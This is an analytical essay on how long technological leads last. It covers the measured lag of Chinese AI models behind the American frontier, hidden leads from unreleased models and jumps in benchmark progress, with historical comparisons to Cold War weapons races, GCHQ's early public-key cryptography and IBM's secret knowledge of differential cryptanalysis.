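Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The best open-weight models of early 2026 were all Chinese, so this average must differ from the four-month lag for open-weight models mostly because the two estimates cover different periods and use different methods.

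The US government's estimates are similar. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests and combines the results with a method like Epoch's. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). The look-up method on Epoch's scores gives a close figure for the same model, 8.5 months, even though the two indices use different sets of tests.

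China had a better model than DeepSeek's. Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 four days earlier, and it was five months behind on Epoch's ECI, so treating CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek as China's lag would overstate it by three months on that index. CAISI's next estimate used a stronger model, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months. On cyber tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of just over four months.

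Other reports make the gap sound much smaller. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a 2.7% difference between the best American and Chinese models. In October, The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap was 3%, down from 9% in May. That estimate came from LiveBench, a test on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4.

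It is hard to tell from a 2.3-point gap in test scores how many months ahead the leader is. If the leaders had been gaining 2 points a year on that test, the gap would be more than a year's lag, but if they had been gaining 20, it would be about six weeks. Small gaps are also to be expected on a saturated benchmark.

By late November, estimates were moving the other way. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the lag could grow to nine months because of tighter export controls and new defences against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Part of the support for this projection is weak, because the article cites Epoch's estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 as a general gap, when Epoch measured it only on cybersecurity.

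The size of this lag has become a policy question. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. They would also need to specify which lag they mean. If American developers stopped, the relevant measure would be the forward-looking gap, the time China would need to reach their present level.

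scaling01 has the only estimate of that gap among these sources. By the blogger's trend line, Chinese models would reach 161 points in March 2027, with a 90% range from late December 2026 to mid-June. For an American pause starting in mid-July 2026, that would have allowed nearly eight months, compared with a backward-looking gap of about five. The estimate assumes that Chinese progress would continue at the same pace without new American models to learn from, which could easily be too optimistic about China.

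### Private tests and measured gaps

On 27 October 2026, the gap between open and closed models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index went from 3 points to 12 because Artificial Analysis replaced several of the index's tests. For the first time, most of the index (60%) used private questions or withheld answers. Developers cannot train on questions they have never seen, so a model whose score comes partly from practice on public tests should do worse on private ones.

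The 12-point gap understated how far open models trailed, because Moonshot had not yet released the weights of the best "open" model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best models that anyone could download scored 32, 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. One was a later version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the model that trailed by 3% on LiveBench.

Private tests may have exposed open-weight developers who had trained for the public ones, but Artificial Analysis also removed three tests, added two and made others harder. Harder tests can widen a gap without any cheating, because they separate models that had all been scoring near the top.

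CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software problems, and on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language. The raw gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 was 6 points on the public test and 36 on the private one. Scores bunch together near the top of a test, and comparing odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) corrects for much of this.

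| Compared with GLM-5.2 | Odds ratio on the public test | Odds ratio on the private test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were much further ahead on the private test, as the training explanation predicts, but Opus 4.8 was not. Opus 4.8 may also have benefited from the public test, or it may be worse at translating programs. One test of each kind isn't enough to tell which. Still, CAISI found GLM-5.2 well below even the older Claude Opus 4.6 on PortBench, whereas Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding.

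The measured lag also depends on the index. On an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 found Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind in July, about a third of its lag on the ECI. The blogger trusts the ECI more for general ability, because 58% of the Artificial Analysis index consisted of agent tasks and short coding problems, and its weights were set by hand. But the ECI may overstate the ability of open-weight models tuned to public benchmarks, so five months is more likely to be too low than too high for Kimi K3.

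### Leads that outsiders cannot see

All these lags run from one public release to another. A developer that finishes a model and keeps it private is further ahead than its public scores suggest. The correction is

true lag = measured lag + the leader's delay before release − the follower's delay before release

If a follower appears to be five months behind, but the leader held its model back for three months before release and the follower for one, the true lag is seven months. Equal delays cancel out. scaling01 thinks American developers test for safety more thoroughly than Chinese ones, which could add about a month to China's lag.

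Anthropic may have held a hidden lead with Claude Mythos Preview. Its staff could use a version of the model from 24 February 2026, but Anthropic didn't announce it until 7 April, and then restricted access to selected organisations. The model has no ECI score, but scaling01 estimates that it would be 161, with a 90% interval from 158 to 166. The best public model on 24 February scored about 156, so Anthropic may have been 5 points, or four months, ahead of anything the public could use. That advantage over public models lasted 58 days, until OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro.

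But the February version may have been weaker than the one Anthropic announced. OpenAI must have had GPT-5.5 Pro for some time before releasing it, and nobody outside the company knows how long. The four months is therefore Anthropic's lead over the best publicly available model, and its lead over OpenAI could have been much smaller.

Government testers at CAISI ran Mythos Preview with its outer safety filters switched off, and it scored 57% on the exploit test, against 41% for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released to the public seven weeks after announcing Mythos, scored 38%. Judged by Opus 4.8, Anthropic would have seemed level with OpenAI at best. But GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview 71% to 66% on a second cyber test, a collection of hacking puzzles, so Anthropic's hidden lead did not extend to everything.

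Outsiders sometimes see only the output of an unreleased model. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so mathematicians could confirm those results without access to the model. The results set a minimum for the model's ability in mathematics, but they don't show how many problems it failed to solve or whether it is better than public models at other work. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, from May, as unreleased and without a score.

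Known delays in public release give a rough idea of how much to allow for. Google gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon and released it to everyone else 13 days later. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview 105 days before the public got Claude Fable 5, a model of similar strength. OpenAI released o3 to the public 117 days after announcing it. A delay of two weeks to four months is enough to reverse the order of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose public models are usually closer together than that. Delays could reverse the order of the United States and China only if Chinese developers held back their best models for many months longer than American developers did.

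## Sudden jumps in progress and whether they create leads

In 1987, physicists raised the record temperature for superconductivity (the complete loss of electrical resistance in a cold material) from 35 to 93 kelvin. At the pace of the previous 75 years, that gain would have taken about 140 years. Yet the record passed to a related material within about a year. Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress doesn't show how long the lead will last, because that depends on how fast rivals move afterwards.

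### Measuring a jump in years

The research group AI Impacts, in *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, calls a jump a *discontinuity* and measures how many years early a new record came. Researchers first choose a metric, such as the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts. They then decide whether the earlier records fit a straight line or an exponential curve, and work out the average yearly gain. For a straight line, the size of the jump is

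years early = (new record − old record) / earlier yearly gain − years since the old record

The record temperature for superconductivity rose from 4.2 kelvin in 1911, with mercury, to 35 kelvin in 1986, with a ceramic, an average gain of 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987, the compound YBa2Cu3O7 reached 93 kelvin. That added 58 kelvin, or 141 years of progress at the old rate. Because one year had passed since the previous record, the discontinuity is 140 years.

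The result depends heavily on the curve chosen for the earlier trend. If the record had been growing by a constant percentage each year, the same compound would have come less than 35 years early. Nuño Sempere, a researcher who ran his own case studies, met the same problem with the time it takes to travel around the Earth. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Yuri Gagarin's 1961 orbit is one year ahead of a straight-line trend but 27.5 years ahead if every halving of the time counts equally.

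AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years of progress and large if it is worth more. It calls a discontinuity *robust* if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to be a real surprise.

### Ten jumps of more than a century

Grace (2020) reported that ten events had produced large, robust discontinuities.

| Year | Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
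|---|---|---|---|
| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | SS *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun (German artillery) | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
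| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive energy per weight | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental missile | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| 1987 | YBa2Cu3O7 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Another five events were robust jumps worth between 10 and 100 years of progress: the warship HMS *Warrior*, the Eiffel Tower, the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, pellets that left the Earth in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa.

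The project's main page, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), gives a much larger total of 88 discontinuities. Some events count more than once because they broke several trends. The 1919 flight, for example, set records for carrying both passengers and military payloads. The 88 discontinuities came from 63 events, and for 48 of those the earlier trend was too unclear for the jump to count as robust. That leaves Grace's 15. (She gives the number of trends as 37 at the start of her article and 38 at the end. The main page has 38.)

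Four of the ten largest jumps were in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The flight of 1919 produced such a large jump because aircraft had improved steadily for 16 years before they could make the crossing. The Wright brothers' first aircraft had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, which ocean liners did not average until 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean in 1903, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. But aircraft needed a range of about 1,600 miles to compete, and by the time they had it, they were four times as fast as the fastest liner. Grace thinks that someone watching rockets could have predicted the missile jump in the same way.

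Nuclear weapons and the new superconductors both involved a big change in basic science. The *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun had more to do with unusual aims. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel made the *Great Eastern* about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, and it lost money for years. The German army apparently wanted to frighten Parisians with the gun, and accepted a small payload and poor accuracy in exchange for range.

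Jumps were much more common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in how well the product did its job. AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 discontinuities per trend across 16 trends in product features, but a total of two, neither large, across six trends in overall product performance. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in explosive energy per unit of weight but did not clearly lower the cost per unit of explosive energy. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is closer to a measure of overall performance, so the lower rate is the better guide to how often it jumps, though that rate comes from only six trends.

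Plenty of famous inventions produced no discontinuity of even ten years. Penicillin produced none in American syphilis deaths, and there were none in particle accelerators or communications bandwidth. The two AI trends were also smooth. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a trend that was two years long. Progress in chess programs was so steady that Grace called a 2008 result four years ahead of the trend "eye-catching".

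### How common jumps are

Twelve of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied, or 32%, contained at least one large, robust discontinuity. That overstates how common such jumps are, because the group started with around 90 suggestions of abrupt progress, collected partly by offering a bounty, and investigated the promising ones for which it could find data. It calls its frequencies "a loose upper bound".

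Sempere tried to avoid this bias in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had probably not selected for abruptness. He thought 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big (24% of the 50 technologies). Assuming a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, he estimated that 4 in 50 technologies, or roughly 10%, have a large, robust discontinuity at some point.

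This sample is less biased, but the judgments are looser. Sempere mostly read the Wikipedia article on each technology and based his judgment on that. His *Added techprior database* (2020) records a big discontinuity in aviation on the grounds that the Wright brothers were "more analytical and capable than any before them", which is a qualitative judgment rather than a measurement. He acknowledged that his interest in discontinuities may have led him to see too many.

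In the comments, a member of the AI Impacts project compared the two lists. Eight technologies appeared on both, and AI Impacts had found discontinuities in three of them, close to the one-third that Sempere assumed. The commenter also noted that some of Sempere's categories, such as robotics, are very broad. A broad field is likely to contain a jump somewhere, even if jumps are rare in any one technology.

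Another commenter thought the exercise missed the point, since almost anything looks continuous with enough data and hindsight. European ships had improved gradually, but that made no difference to the Aztecs. This is a fair warning about leads, because even smooth progress can leave a rival helpless if the rival is far enough behind or isn't watching.

For AI, Sempere raised his estimate of the chance of a large, robust discontinuity to 30%. If there is going to be one, he estimated a 2% chance of it arriving each year. Together, these figures imply a 5% or 6% chance of one within ten years. He said he had not made the adjustment in a principled way, and that the historical rates might apply only while humans do the research.

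### When a jump becomes a lead

Other researchers soon broke the record set by the 1987 superconductor because its discovery led them to a series of similar ceramics. By 1988 the record was around 125 kelvin. The atomic bomb, a far bigger jump, gave the United States a monopoly of only a few years.

The *Great Eastern* kept its lead much longer. Sempere found that nobody built a longer ship until 1899, and he counted this as a discontinuity of 41 years. AI Impacts put the discontinuity at about 400 years, based on tonnage and displacement. The figures differ partly because of the choice of metric and partly because AI Impacts estimated how long the old trend would have taken to produce such a ship, while Sempere measured the length of the lead, meaning how long it took for someone to build a longer ship.

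The 400-year estimate also depends on assuming that ship sizes would grow linearly or exponentially. Warships had been growing faster than that, and on a curve that matches their growth, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Its lead lasted decades longer than that. Rivals had little reason to copy the ship, because its owners never filled its holds.

The first transatlantic telegraph cable had no competitors, but it broke after about a month. Replacing it took eight years, mostly because investors had lost confidence. A jump therefore gives a lasting lead only if the leader can keep the technology working and rivals either can't copy it or don't want to. AI developers certainly want to copy each other, so how long a lead in AI lasts depends on how long copying takes.

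### OpenAI's jump in September 2024

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It scored 135.9 on the ECI (135.2 in an older edition). The previous leader, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had scored 130.0 in June, so the top score rose 5.9 points in 84 days. How many months of progress this gain represents depends on how fast scores were rising before it.

| Earlier trend | Points a year | Months early |
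|---|---|---|
| Best scores from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3 | 19 |
| Epoch's trend for models without reasoning | 6 | 9 |
| Epoch's trend in the best scores before April 2024 | 8.3 | 6 |

The 19-month figure is probably too high. Its trend starts with GPT-4, which was well ahead of its time, so progress in the following months looks slow. Nine months is a reasonable central estimate, but o1-preview's score is uncertain. Epoch AI gives it an interval from 129.7 to 139.7, and the bottom of that range is below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score.

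On METR's measure of task length, o1-preview was hardly a jump. In the results Epoch compiled, it could complete half of the tasks that take a person 22 minutes, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could complete half of those that take 19 minutes. Forty days after o1-preview's release, Anthropic released an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could complete half of the tasks that take 30 minutes. The margins of error are wide, but the results give no reason to think OpenAI had moved far ahead at this kind of work.

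DeepSeek-R1 was the first rival to match o1-preview on the ECI, on 20 January 2025, so DeepSeek took 130 days to match a jump worth about nine months of earlier progress. OpenAI stayed in the lead for 194 days because it had released a stronger model, o1, in December. If OpenAI had released nothing new until February, a Chinese model would have topped the index in January.

OpenAI made three jumps of similar size in less than two years, and its rivals matched each one faster than the one before. The gains below use scores from a single edition of the index. The September row uses o1-mini, which came out on the same day as o1-preview and scored slightly higher.

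| OpenAI release | Gain over the previous best | First rival to match it | Days until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 7.2 points | Claude 3 Opus | 352 |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 6.4 points | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| o1, December 2024 | 5.9 points | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98 |

Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but the gains shrank by less than a fifth while the time taken to match them fell by almost three-quarters. A forecast based only on the size of each jump would have badly overestimated how long the second and third leads would last.

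One explanation is that progress sped up for everyone. This often happened in the historical cases too. Fifteen of the trends Grace studied sharply changed pace, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models brought both a one-off jump and progress two to three times as fast as before on three of its four measures. Those three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration.

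The lead implied by a jump depends on whether it is calculated from the rate of progress before or after the speed-up. Dividing the 5.9-point jump by the old rate of 6 points a year gives almost a year, or about nine months after subtracting the time since the last record. Dividing by the newer rate of 14 points a year gives five months, much closer to the 130 days that DeepSeek needed. While the old rate shows how surprising a jump was, the new rate is a better guide to how long the lead will last, provided that rivals can use the new method too.

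Reasoning models may not fully explain the faster trend. The LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that the trend seems to have begun in February or March 2024, months before o1-preview, and that several models without reasoning fit it. o1-preview was also less than two months ahead of the trend of 15 points a year that Epoch found from April 2024 on. But Epoch's range for the date of the change runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so the data can't settle the matter.

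No jump on the ECI since 2023 comes close to ten years of progress at the earlier rate. At the slowest earlier rate, 3.3 points a year, such a jump would need more than 33 points, roughly the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out three years later. GPT-4's gain of 7.2 points would equal ten years of progress only if earlier models had been improving by about 0.65 points a year. They had improved much faster, although scores from before 2023 are very rough. More recent gains have been smaller. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* observes that new leaders now arrive more often but add less.

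Ten years is a strange threshold for AI, though, because the field improves so fast that even a one-year jump is a large change in ability. The threshold suits bridges and ships, whose records might stand for decades.

### Whether advanced AI will arrive in a jump

AI safety researchers disagree about how much these precedents apply to advanced AI. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky have debated the question at length, and they disagree partly about whether AI will resemble past technologies at all.

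The best argument for a jump is that steady progress can pass a threshold. Aircraft passed one when they became able to cross the Atlantic, and nuclear weapons have one because a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. Suppose a research project has 100 steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish fewer than 1% of its projects. At 99% it will finish 37%, and at 99.9% it will finish 90%. An index that tracks the individual steps would show modest gains while the AI went from useless to reliable. If the projects are AI research, each success could also speed up the next.

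In the discussion of Sempere's survey, one commenter argued that a discontinuity in any strategically important ability would be enough to be dangerous, even without a jump in overall performance. For example, GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, might have predicted text about as well as expected but been a big jump in writing code, though the commenter doubted that it was. This makes a dangerous jump more likely than the record of any single metric suggests, because it could happen in many different abilities.

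The best argument against a jump is that AI improves predictably as developers spend more on it, and they already spend heavily. Another commenter in the same discussion considered a secret five-year project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which would cost about $1 trillion, compared with about $100 million for the largest AI projects at the time. At the rate AI computation was then growing, even that 10,000-fold increase would have put the project slightly less than four years ahead, well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. Budgets have grown a great deal since, so a secret project could no longer outspend everyone else by as much.

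That argument is strong against a jump caused by money but weaker against one caused by crossing a threshold, which ordinary spending could do. The smooth rise of the ECI doesn't rule out a threshold either, because equal gains in points don't necessarily mean equal gains in what an AI can accomplish. A gain of a few points is still by far the safest forecast for the next model release, but past releases are much weaker evidence about a system that can do most AI research by itself.

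A developer could also gain a long lead without any jump. If one company improved by 28 points a year and its rivals by 14, it would gain almost 6 points on them in five months, as much as o1-preview gained in one jump. According to Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, but warned that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal. The estimate covered only Anthropic, and if its rivals have sped up just as much, the doubling gives Anthropic no advantage measured in months.

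## Lead lengths in weapons, spaceflight and cryptography

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the United States. In 1961, the United States sent its first person into space 23 days after the Soviet Union. Both are lags between countries, so the closest equivalent in AI is China's lag behind the United States, which Epoch AI puts at seven months on average since 2023.

### Six races between the superpowers

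In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six technology races between the two superpowers, with the year each country succeeded and the rough gap in months. The table puts them in date order and adds exact dates where a single test or flight marks the success.

| Milestone | First | Second | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 16 July 1945 | Soviet Union, 29 August 1949 | 49 |
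| Fusion bomb | United States, 1 November 1952 | Soviet Union, 22 November 1955 | 37 |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, 4 October 1957 | United States, 31 January 1958 | 4 |
| Intercontinental missile in service | United States, September 1959 | Soviet Union, January 1960 | 4 |
| Crewed spaceflight | Soviet Union, 12 April 1961 | United States, 5 May 1961 | 1 |
| Multiple warheads in service | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | about 60 |

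The last row covers missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at its own target. Bostrom estimates the lead at 60 months, but the calendar years alone are consistent with any lead from four to six years.

The second country took four months or less in three of the six races and at least three years in the other three, so no race had a lag close to the median of about 20 months.

Three of the rows depend on what counts as success. Bostrom's table dates the Soviet fusion bomb to 1953, which would make the lag nine months, but his estimate of 36 months fits only the test of 1955. The 1953 bomb used some fusion, but the 1955 bomb was the first Soviet one to get most of its power from fusion. In crewed spaceflight, the American flight of May 1961 did not reach orbit, as Yuri Gagarin's had. John Glenn became the first American to orbit the Earth in February 1962, ten months after Gagarin.

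Judging the missile race by first flight changes the winner. The Soviet Union flew a missile over an intercontinental distance in August 1957, 15 months before the United States managed a full-range flight in November 1958. Depending on the definitions chosen for these three races, the median lag ranges from 7 to 26 months.

The number of lead changes depends just as much on which milestone counts. In the table, the winner changes four times out of a possible five. Dating a missile from its first long flight instead gives the Soviet Union three wins in a row and reduces the number of changes to two. Counts of AI leads have the same problem when a developer announces a model months before releasing it.

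The three short lags are also not fully independent, because they all depended mainly on how far each country had got with large rockets. The Soviet R-7 missile launched the first satellite and, with an extra stage, the first person into space. The first American satellite and the first American astronaut both went up on versions of the Redstone missile. The three lags therefore provide less evidence than three unrelated cases would.

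Other countries took much longer. In Bostrom's table, the third country was five to nine years behind the first in five of the technologies, and 42 years behind in crewed spaceflight, where China became the third in 2003. Some followers overtook others. France tested a fission bomb four years before China, but China tested a fusion bomb in 1967, a year before France.

Bostrom chose technologies that both superpowers badly wanted, for military reasons or for prestige. The country that was behind often had help from spies and published research, and it knew from its rival's success that the technology was possible. Leads lasted far longer when rivals had less information. For example, China kept its monopoly on silk for more than two thousand years. AI developers watch each other at least as closely as the superpowers did, so the Cold War races are a better comparison than silk, though Bostrom's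 sample includes only races in which a determined rival was close behind.

### What the atomic monopoly was worth

Secret ideas contributed little to the American lead in nuclear weapons. Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that the discovery of fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei, became public in January 1939. Within about a week, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each realised that it might allow a chain reaction. The physicist Leo Szilard had thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret because of its military uses. He asked Joliot-Curie's team not to publish, but they did so in March and April, and by the end of April Germany had a secret nuclear project. All five major powers in the Second World War eventually attempted to build a bomb.

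The United States did not have the lead for the first half of the war. A badly run committee with little money was in charge of its programme, and Britain was ahead on theory. The British pointed out that a uranium bomb needs fast neutrons, which the Americans had missed for two years. With slow neutrons, heat pushes the uranium apart before the reaction can finish.

Once the American government committed itself to building an atomic bomb, it spent $1.8 billion in three years, compared with $15 million in the previous three. About 60% of the budget went on separating the rare, explosive form of uranium from the common form. The Soviet Union had a programme from 1939 but gave it low priority after Germany invaded in 1941, and in 1943 it had only about 20 scientists. It was also short of uranium.

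The lag could easily have been longer. Soviet spies had great success inside the American and British projects, and the head of the Soviet programme thought that uranium captured in Germany had brought his first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. The lag could also have been shorter if someone had found a cheaper method. Ord notes that after the war, small American and Soviet teams got centrifuges to separate uranium about 50 times more efficiently than the methods the Americans had paid for, and the changes that made them work were fairly minor. A lead that seems to rest on enormous spending may therefore depend on nobody having found a cheaper method yet.

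Some people wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both favoured threatening or launching a nuclear strike before the Soviet Union had a bomb. In 1946 the American government instead proposed the Baruch Plan, under which it would give up the monopoly if an international agency took control of uranium mining and nuclear technology, and if the great powers gave up their United Nations veto on nuclear matters. Stalin expected the other members to outvote him and refused.

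Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage in these years, or could have got one. In Katja Grace's online reading group, one participant argued that the Americans might have been able to dominate the world if they had attacked Soviet cities in the first year and replaced their bombs quickly. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing a huge amount of territory, much of its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities would probably not have crippled it and might have prompted it to overrun the rest of Europe.

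The practical details support the sceptic, at least for the early years. The United States still had fewer than 100 bombs in 1948, most with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT, and by some accounts only a handful were ready to use. Slow propeller-driven bombers would have had to carry them past the new jet fighters. The monopoly was nearly over by the time the arsenal was large enough to be decisive.

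The Americans also didn't know how long their lead would last. Some planners expected the Soviets to need ten or twenty years to catch up, and a government that expects to be ahead for twenty years has little reason to start a war in the third year. A leader has to act on a forecast, because it can't be sure how long its lead will last until the lead ends.

The US military advantage lasted longer than 49 months, since after its first test in 1949 the Soviet Union was still far from having an arsenal that could reach America. Even this longer lead did not bring domination, partly because the US government was unwilling to kill millions of people in a war it had started. Another government might have chosen differently. Grace also pointed out that even if the country could have dominated the world this way, it would have been hard for any small group inside it to do so. An AI company would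 likewise need far more than a technical lead to use that lead as a state could.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Nuclear tests and satellites are hard to hide, but in cryptography the leader often keeps a discovery secret. Such a lead has three dates: when the leader made the discovery, when outsiders rediscovered it, and when the public learned that the leader had been first.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to share a secret key beforehand, so armies had to distribute and protect vast quantities of keys. Public-key cryptography lets people send secret messages without first sharing a secret. James Ellis, who worked for Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, thought of it years before anyone published it.

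In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis traces the idea to a wartime report from Bell Telephone. It described a phone system in which the listener added noise to the line and subtracted it at their own end. An eavesdropper heard speech buried in noise, although the two callers had never shared a key. The system worked because the recipient took part in the encryption. In January 1970, Ellis proved that the same thing was possible with written messages. His proof relied on look-up tables too large to build, so he still needed a practical method.

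Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, gave a method for non-secret encryption on 20 November 1973. The recipient picks two large prime numbers, P and Q, and sends out their product, N. The sender raises the message to the power N, divides by N, and transmits the remainder. The recipient can easily undo this with P and Q, but anyone else would have to work out the primes from N, which takes far too long if they are large.

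If the primes are 5 and 7, N is 35. To send the number 2, the sender divides 2^35 by 35 and transmits the remainder, 18. The recipient uses the primes to work out two smaller exponents, 5 and 3. Dividing 18^5 by 7 leaves a remainder of 2, and so does dividing 18^3 by 5. The only number below 35 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by either 7 or 5 is 2, the original message.

Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described nearly the same method as GCHQ's, now called RSA, in a memo of 4 April 1977. Their version lets the recipient choose a power other than N for the sender to use. Ellis calls the differences superficial. GCHQ had the practical method 40 months before them, and the basic idea 77 months before Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key cryptography at a conference in June 1976.

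GCHQ's lead on a third technique is harder to date. Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. They start from a public number x. One picks a secret number a and sends x^a, and the other picks a secret number b and sends x^b. They use a kind of arithmetic in which it is very hard to find the power from the result. Each then raises the number they received to their own secret power, so both end up with x^(ab), which an eavesdropper cannot easily calculate.

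*Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (Williamson, 1976) described the key exchange on 10 August 1976, three months before Diffie and Hellman published it. Ellis says Williamson had thought of it much earlier, though it came after a clumsier scheme of January 1974. *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974) notes that the earlier scheme sent three bits for every bit of message. Williamson's lead was therefore between three months and just under three years.

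GCHQ revealed all this on 16 December 1997. The same day, Blaze's *secret history of the development of PK crypto* (1997) recommended Ellis's account to a cryptography mailing list. The three men's own papers are better evidence than many later summaries. For example, the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* dates all three men's work to 1973, but their papers run from 1970 to 1976.

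The evidence that GCHQ was first comes from GCHQ itself, which benefits from the claim. Campbell, in *Going to War over Prime Numbers* (1999), reports that GCHQ posted web versions of selected papers but wouldn't provide copies of the originals. Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, called this "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Diffie himself accepted that GCHQ had been first. Campbell is more doubtful about a claim by a former director of the American National Security Agency (NSA) that the NSA had discovered public-key methods in the early 1970s. Nobody has verified that claim, and the director may have been thinking of British work.

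GCHQ got very little out of its lead. By August 1976, Williamson had "come to doubt the whole theory" because he couldn't prove that his method was secure. He said he lacked the background to follow the relevant research on computational complexity. He also estimated that a minicomputer would need about five minutes for each exchange of keys. He could ask only colleagues with clearance for help, while an academic could have consulted the best mathematicians in the world.

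GCHQ worked out the mathematics years before outsiders did, but it never led in applying it, and outsiders were soon ahead. A designer of American systems for verifying arms treaties told Campbell that he first read in *Scientific American* about digital signatures, which use public-key methods to prove who sent a message. By 1986, American monitoring equipment around a Soviet nuclear test site used RSA.

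### Secret attacks on codes

The longest well-documented secret lead in cryptography was in a method of breaking codes. IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, and the American government adopted it for civilian use in 1977. DES scrambles each block of a message 16 times, using a secret key and eight look-up tables called S-boxes. IBM refused to explain how it had chosen the tables, so people suspected for years that the NSA had hidden a weakness in DES.

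In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, Biham and Shamir (1990) published an attack that could break a shortened, eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. The attacker has the target machine encrypt pairs of messages that differ in known places. The key flips the same bits in both messages, so the difference between them stays the same. DES's substitution tables, called S-boxes, then change the difference in partly predictable ways. For one input difference, 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs produce the same output difference, compared with 2 if all 16 possible output differences were equally common. With enough message pairs, the attacker can recognise a likely pattern of differences and work back to the key.

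IBM knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, revealed that the designers called it the "T attack" and built the S-boxes to resist it. For example, they required that no more than 8 of the 32 input pairs with a given difference produce the same output difference. As a result, the attack on full DES needs about 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choosing, which makes it impractical. After talking to the NSA, IBM kept the technique secret to protect the country's advantage over foreign codebreakers. Outsiders published the method in 1990, 16 years after IBM knew of it, and IBM admitted its earlier knowledge four years later.

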